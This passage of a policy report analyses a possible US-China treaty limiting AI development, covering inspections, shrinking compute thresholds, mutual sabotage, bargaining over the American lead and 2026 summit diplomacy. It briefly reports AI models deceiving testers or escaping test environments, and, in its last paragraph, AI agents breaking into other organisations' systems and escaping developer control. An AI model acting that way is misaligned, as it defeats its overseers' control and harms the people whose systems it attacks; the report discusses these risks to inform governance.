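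**Inspecting on short notice.** Under MIRI's draft, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's order, up to 20 times a year. Nobody could remove a large data centre in a day, but a developer could easily erase a model or send a copy elsewhere. A surprise inspection is therefore much better at finding hidden chips than at proving what the chips had been used for.

A secret project needs researchers, electricians and suppliers, and some of them may be frightened of what they are building. The draft treaty would protect anyone who reported a violation and offer them and their families asylum. It would not pay them, partly because a government might see payment as bribing its citizens to betray it. Intelligence agencies would add intercepted messages and their own informants. These sources matter most for small research projects, which use too few chips to be detected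 by satellite.

Much of the monitoring a treaty would need already works for other technologies. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites, and American regulators station two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The main technology still missing is a chip that can report its own use and resist tampering by a government.

| Method | State of development |
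|---|---|
| Satellites, power data, sales records | In use |
| Cameras and resident inspectors | In use at nuclear sites |
| Slow cables between chips | Possible with present equipment, but a new training method could defeat them |
| Repeating declared work | Needs development |
| Secure monitoring built into chips | Two to five years to develop, then one to four to install |

The times in the last row come from Scher and colleagues, who take most of them from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and others. Weaker versions of the monitoring might be ready within months. The shorter installation time assumes that engineers can add the monitoring to existing chips, while the longer one assumes that factories have to make new chips. If development starts now, governments could have secure monitoring in three to nine years. Until then they would need people on site, who would see more than a state wants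 to show its rival.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the American government start a project now to develop these methods, with a defence contract for Nvidia, to keep the option of a treaty. This is good advice even if the government hasn't decided whether it wants a treaty, because the research doesn't commit it to anything and delay could rule a treaty out.

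### Why a fixed limit becomes looser

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that factor is *g*, then after *t* years a fixed limit on computing power allows capabilities that would have required *g*^*t* times the limit at the start. The table compares this estimate with a much faster rate, a factor of 16 each year.

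| Years without a revision | Threefold gain a year | Sixteenfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 9 | 256 |
| 3 | 27 | 4,096 |

A developer limited to 10²⁴ operations could match today's 10²⁷-operation models after a little over six years at the slower rate, or two and a half years at the faster rate. Real progress is less regular. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

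To keep capability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit as fast as methods improved. After two years, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 10²³ at the slower rate and 4 × 10²¹ at the faster one. The latter is less than the amount that MIRI's draft lets anyone use without approval. If the parties let the limit become twice as high as it should be before correcting it, they would have to revise it every seven or eight months at the slower rate and every three months at the faster one.

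The draft's review conferences, held every three years, would be much too slow to keep the limit up to date. Its technical body can propose changes at any time, and the body's director can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but that change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. If either withholds approval, the old limit returns, and it allows more capable AI each year as research advances. The parties could instead agree at the start that the limit will fall by two thirds each year unless both countries vote to stop it. A country that wanted a looser limit would then have to persuade its rival. However, the limit would become needlessly strict if research slowed.

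The threshold for registering chips would have to fall too. After two years, the limit of 16 H100s that a person may own without registering would have to drop to fewer than two at the slower rate, or to a sixteenth of one at the faster rate, which is less than the power of most home computers. No inspectorate could monitor all of those, which is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. A treaty meant to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants could still work despite a threefold gain if the parties revised it on time. A treaty meant to last for decades would also have to stop most of the research.

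### Sabotage in place of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states may restrain each other without a treaty. If one state came close to building a superintelligence, the others would be in danger whether it kept control of the system or lost it. They would therefore sabotage the project, by hacking it or, if necessary, by attacking its data centres. Each state can foresee this, so each should be deterred from trying. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and claims that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

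*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this would become very unstable if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers, because missiles would then be the only way to stop them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state thinks its rival's project has a 90% chance of success, and that success would do the state 100 units of harm. Retaliation would do it 20 units of harm after a cyberattack and 60 after a missile strike, which would stop the project nine times in ten.

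| The state's choice | Expected loss if a cyberattack works 60% of the time | Expected loss if it works 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90 | 90 |
| Cyberattack | 56 | 87.5 |
| Missile strike | 69 | 69 |

A state prefers a cyberattack to a missile strike when cyberattacks usually work, but better computer security reverses that preference. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect their models' weights from theft, and some of the same defences would keep out saboteurs.

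Deciding when to attack is just as difficult. A nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked before it retaliates, but a saboteur has to act on incomplete evidence, before the rival's project succeeds. A training run meant to achieve military dominance may look like one meant to improve a programming tool. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that setting the thresholds for escalation has no tidy technical solution. They suggest that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them. Remote data centres would reduce deaths in an attack, but they would also make it easier for a government to order a strike. Letting rivals see inside would require much of the inspection that a treaty would, but there would be no agreed limit to check against.

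Past sabotage offers little guidance. In 2010 a cyberattack, reportedly by the United States and Israel, destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but decided against it. Today the United States and China could each retaliate against the other with nuclear weapons.

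MIRI's draft treaty, like mutual sabotage, relies on threats, since it allows members to attack a project that breaks the rules. Its advantage is that everyone would know the rules beforehand, so a developer could avoid breaking them. Mutual sabotage might stop a final bid for dominance, but it gives companies no reason to slow down until they approach whatever point would provoke their rivals to attack.

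### How far is AI like nuclear weapons?

Both proposals rely on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues liken AI chips to uranium, and the comparison holds well for scarcity, since advanced chips come from far fewer sources than uranium does. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. But the number of chips needed for a model of a given capability falls every year, while the plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. China is also building its own chip supply chain, so a treaty that depends on scarce chips would be easier to enforce now than in ten years.

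Large data centres are about as visible as nuclear plants, but it is harder to check what they are used for. An inspector at an enrichment plant can measure whether the uranium is suitable for a reactor or a bomb, while the same chips can serve customers at one time and train a forbidden model at another. AI is close to the "dead zone" for arms control under the test that Vaynman and Volpe apply to other technologies, because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spreading throughout the economy.

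Private ownership is only a modest obstacle, because governments already inspect privately owned nuclear and chemical plants. If the American government had to take a company's chips, the Constitution would require it to pay for them. The cost would be large, and the companies would lobby hard against the seizure.

AI's civilian value is a bigger problem. A country can have nuclear power without a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer reactors in exchange for not building weapons. With AI, the valuable product and the dangerous one may be the same model. A system that is better at writing software is probably also better at breaking into computers and at building its successor. MIRI's draft would keep today's models and allow narrow ones, but countries that joined would give up whatever more capable general models could have done for medicine or science.

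The clearest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a model's weights can be copied. Inspectors could confirm that the Soviet Union had destroyed a missile by watching it happen, but nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, and a thief can take a copy without removing the original. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it. A treaty on AI therefore has to stop a dangerous model before its training is complete, whereas nuclear treaties have often limited weapons that already existed.

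The last difference is the source of the danger. A nuclear weapon is dangerous mainly because a government may decide to use it, and the threat of retaliation can change that decision. If the main danger of AI is that a rival will use an obedient system as a weapon, each government has the familiar reason to cheat, because it wants the weapon it hopes to deny the other. If the main danger is that developers will lose control, a government that cheats and wins may destroy itself, and the threat of retaliation can't prevent this because nobody would have decided to cause the disaster.

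Fear of losing control of AI gives states a better reason to keep a treaty, but it also leaves less room for failure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived with four nuclear states outside it, while Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many. Two governments could also sign the same treaty for different reasons, one because it fears its rival and the other because it fears the technology. They would fall out as soon as one of them believed it had learned to control a superintelligence, because it would want to resume work and its rival would have more reason than ever to object.

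## Could the United States and China strike a bargain?

The United States and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026, after a single inconclusive round in Geneva in 2024. Neither has offered to limit how fast its developers make their models more capable. The plan for new talks dates from Trump's visit to Beijing in May, after which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would be about keeping powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*

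### What they have agreed

The two governments' written accounts of the Washington summit in September, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word. In them, the governments announce a regular dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. But the White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respects the American phrase.

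The channel has no published rules. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and he warned against "illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

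Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) had already reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails".

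China's official account of the meeting, posted by its embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks from AI and keep AI under human control. Trump asks for more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding on military decisions.

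| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Agreed | Agreed |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent expected it | Exchange of views on risks and benefits |
| Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | AI in general should stay under human control |
| Joint guardrails | Agreed, according to Trump | Not mentioned |
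| Limit on pace | Refused | Refused |

The evidence for the "minimum guardrails" is what American officials have said, and nobody has published their terms. China may well accept the principle of human control over military decisions, since Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new understanding would work. An officer who approves every target a machine suggests, each within a few seconds, would still count as "involved". In any case, the promise concerns how armies use AI and would not slow anyone's development of it.

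The incident channel could be more useful, because it might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, thinks a serious AI incident might make Beijing reconsider its open-weight releases. But *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the Trivium China Podcast episode in which she appears, also warns that, judging by its handling of COVID-19, China might close itself off rather than share what had happened.

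### What each side says it wants

Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good". Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, 2026). In September he had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of a year or more (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent argues that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead.

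Beijing rejects a slowdown for a different reason. On 14 September its Foreign Ministry rebuked Amodei's essay, which had described the race as one between democratic and authoritarian governments (Lim, 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). The state newspaper China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Schaefer thinks China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Chinese officials also treat American attempts to ban distillation as an effort to preserve technological dominance.

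Amodei's plan leaves China until last, so it would have looked one-sided in Beijing even without the language about authoritarian states. Lim says China wants an equal role when countries set the standards. In July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Trump wrote in September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*). That is true of pace, but Xi asked for more on safety. According to the official record in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI and "draw on each other's strengths, not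 guard against each other". That last phrase was probably a complaint about export controls.

### Who gives up the lead?

Even if both governments wanted to slow down, they would still have to decide what happens to the American lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries would move equally fast without a treaty, and the treaty lasts two years. The table shows progress in months at today's speed.

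| Rule | American progress | Chinese progress | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Both go at half speed | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| United States at half speed, China at five eighths | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| One ceiling, 12 months beyond today's Chinese models | 6 | 12 | 0 |

A freeze or an equal cut in speed leaves China in second place. Halving both countries' speed is slightly worse for China than it looks, because China would need a year to make up six months of progress. A common ceiling treats both countries alike, as the most durable arms treaties do, but it eliminates the United States' lead. A higher ceiling would let the United States keep its lead for longer but would allow more dangerous models.

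The United States' lead also protects it against cheating. If both countries promise to go at half speed and China secretly continues at full speed, China gains half a month every month, so inspectors have a year to detect the cheating before China catches up. If the United States had no lead, China would be ahead from the first day. The United States can therefore safely give up more of its lead if inspections are good. China, in turn, has to worry that the United States could abandon the treaty and start the new race ahead.

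Some division of the gains might still suit both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the race carries a 30% risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and that the United States has a 70% chance of winning if there is no disaster. The winner takes benefits worth 1. Racing is then worth 0.49 to the United States (0.7 × 0.7) and 0.21 to China (0.7 × 0.3). If a treaty cut the risk to 10%, both would be better off than racing if the United States received between about 54% and 77% of the benefits and China received the rest.

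The room for a deal shrinks if the danger looks smaller. If the treaty only cut the risk from 5% to 2%, the American share would have to be between 68% and 71%. Overconfidence can make a deal impossible. In the first case, no division works if the two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than about 129%, as when Washington puts its chance at 90% and Beijing puts its own at 40%. In the second case, the limit is 103%. A president who thinks that AI is almost completely good, and that his country is far ahead, has little reason to make concessions for a treaty.

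### Paying in chips

The obvious way to compensate China for staying behind is to sell it better chips, since the United States controls the supply and China has long objected to the export restrictions. But better chips would also speed up China's AI development, which could close the gap that the treaty was meant to preserve.

The United States could reduce this problem by supplying chips linked only by slow cables, which are suitable for running models but not for training large ones. These chips should be valuable to the Chinese government, whose main AI programme aims to spread the technology through industry. Supplying them would hurt America's sales of AI services more than its lead in AI.

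If the United States delivers the chips at the start, China can break the treaty and keep them. Renting China access to chips in data centres outside the country would let the United States cut off that access if China cheated. Suppose cheating would bring China a one-time gain of 10, and the rented computing power is worth 1 per quarter. If China values later gains as much as earlier ones, it does better by complying as long as it expects to keep the access for more than ten quarters.

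In November, however, the American government restricted this kind of access, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. There is no sign in either side's account that it offered to reverse the rule in return for anything. Earlier rules had also changed for reasons unrelated to China's conduct. Beijing will therefore put less trust in any promise of future access, which makes access a weaker incentive.

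China may not want the chips on offer either. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence, and that they had ordered few of them while China built up its own industry. He thought China was probably many years behind. If so, access to better chips would be valuable to China now but less so every year, and the United States would have less to offer the longer it waited.

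Access to each other's markets could be part of a bargain. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes both governments as moving towards bans on the other's models, although Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Dropping the bans would benefit companies in both countries without helping either country reach the frontier faster. But market access would not be enough to secure a deal, because neither government considers access to the other's models worth conceding the lead.

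### Whom else they would need

Almost all frontier developers are in the United States or China, so for now the two countries could slow frontier development without anyone else's consent, but not for long. If the leaders went at half speed, a developer in a third country that was a year behind and continued at full speed would catch up within two years. Other countries also make the chips and chipmaking machines, host data centres, or, like France, have companies that publish open-weight models.

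Many of these countries have joined rival groups. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* counts 26 signatories of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Australia and Singapore have kept up their own talks with Beijing on AI. A treaty would need Pax Silica's chipmakers to refuse sales to violators, and members of the Chinese group, such as Malaysia, to admit inspectors to their data centres.

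Starting with two countries would make it easier to settle the hardest question, what happens to the American lead, because only two governments could veto the answer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began in a similar way, with identical drafts that Washington and Moscow presented in August 1967. Most other countries joined within a few years, but France and China stayed out until 1992, and the treaty's unequal terms still cause resentment. An AI treaty written by two countries would cause the same resentment, and the countries left out could build on open-weight models. The United States and China could bring in the main chipmaking and data-centre countries before signing, offer them supervised computing power, and leave universal membership for later.

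### What a government can promise

A government can promise only what it can make its companies do. Trump could sign an agreement on his own authority, but no statute clearly lets him order every frontier developer to slow down. The US government used export controls against Anthropic in June, and MacCarthy regards such controls as a de facto licensing system. But they determine who may use a model and give officials no regular information about how a company trains the next one.

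China has a similar gap in its written rules. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Regulators can inspect those companies' training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has continuing access to a laboratory during development. A model that a company used only internally could fall outside these rules. A newer Chinese framework, which has no legal force, names recursive self-improvement and models that deceive their testers or escape from test environments, and it asks developers to check safety during training.

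Beijing can make up for this with informal orders, as it did when it told companies to hold off buying H200 chips. It could probably slow its developers within days. But outsiders can't read an informal order or see when officials have quietly withdrawn it. A published Chinese law backed by inspectors would take longer to adopt but would reassure Washington much more.

The American government also needs domestic approval. A treaty requires the support of two thirds of the senators voting, so, like a veto override, it would need at least 11 Republicans. Or both chambers can approve an agreement by simple majorities, as they did with the SALT I Interim Agreement in 1972. When it approved that agreement, Congress asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with smaller strategic forces than the Soviet Union, and Congress today could make a similar demand about the lead in AI.

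The political scientist Robert Putnam described such negotiations in 1988 as "two-level games", in which each leader bargains both with a foreign government and with the people at home who have to accept the result. In the numerical example above, the president would take any American share over 54%. If the last senator he needs insists on 65%, the acceptable range narrows to between 65% and 77%. A deal becomes less likely, but any deal will be better for the United States, because the president can truthfully say that the Senate would refuse anything less. A senator who insisted on 80% would make agreement impossible. Xi faces no comparable vote, so he can make concessions more freely but is less able to claim that domestic opposition prevents him from making them.

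The senators who would vote for a treaty may not be the same ones who want a national law. When Semafor asked senators about the planned talks after Trump's visit to Beijing, the Republican James Lankford supported them and the Democrat Andy Kim was open to them. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who has long sponsored bills to regulate AI, was wary because he doubted China could be trusted and expected it to steal intellectual property.

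### Law first, treaty first, or both?

The case for starting with a national law is that it creates the inspectors and legal powers that a treaty would need. It can also change what companies want. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and by 1986 the American industry's lobby was endorsing international limits, which would bind its foreign competitors too. But if a law slowed American developers unconditionally, China would gain without conceding anything, and the United States would have less to offer in return for Chinese restraint.

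Starting with a treaty avoids that loss. If diplomats got China to slow down too, they could also weaken the most common objection to a law, which is that China will win if America slows down. But Congress may not pass the law needed to carry out a treaty until years after it is signed. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, the Senate approved it in April 1997, and Congress passed the law to carry it out in October 1998. During a similar delay over AI, the American government would have no clear power to keep the promise it had signed.

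Congress could instead pass a conditional law, which would limit the pace of development only once rivals had adopted equivalent limits. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt from the start of this report, a country that restrains itself alone gets 0. A country with a conditional law would get 1 if its rival refused to pass one, the same as if it had passed nothing. If the rival passed one too, each country would get 3 in the prisoner's dilemma or 4 in the stag hunt. Passing the law is never the worse choice in either game, provided that both countries enforce it. If one of them could race in secret despite its law, the prisoner's dilemma would return.

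Somebody would also have to decide whether the rival's limits were equivalent. The European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other rich countries made comparable efforts. It never adopted the 30% target. Leaving the decision to the president is also risky. A 2015 law required the president to certify regularly that Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement. Trump refused to do so in October 2017, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. A technical body could judge compliance from inspections rather than from the wording of Chinese law, and Congress could have the power to overrule it.

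The most promising approach is for Congress to pass a two-part law while the United States negotiates with China. The first part would take effect immediately and cover reporting, chip registers, evaluators inside the companies, and the power to stop a dangerous training run. These measures would reduce the American lead only slightly and would be useful even if China never agreed to a deal. The second part, a limit on the speed of AI development, would take effect only once China had a matching limit, and would lapse if China abandoned its own. American negotiators could then offer a limit that Congress had already approved, and Beijing would know what it had to do to slow American development.

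China might still refuse a matching speed limit, which would keep it in second place, unless the law also set out what it would get in return. Congress would be reluctant to include chip sales in the same law, because House leaders of both parties support tighter controls on them. Trump would also have to sign a limit he has repeatedly rejected. A treaty limiting the pace of AI development is therefore unlikely while he is president, unless a serious accident changes his mind or Xi's.

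Smaller steps are feasible. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They could agree on which incidents each country must report, and how quickly. An obvious first choice would be incidents in which an AI agent escapes its developer's control and attacks computers in the other country. American companies' agents have already broken into other organisations' systems, and neither government could easily tell such an accident from a deliberate attack.
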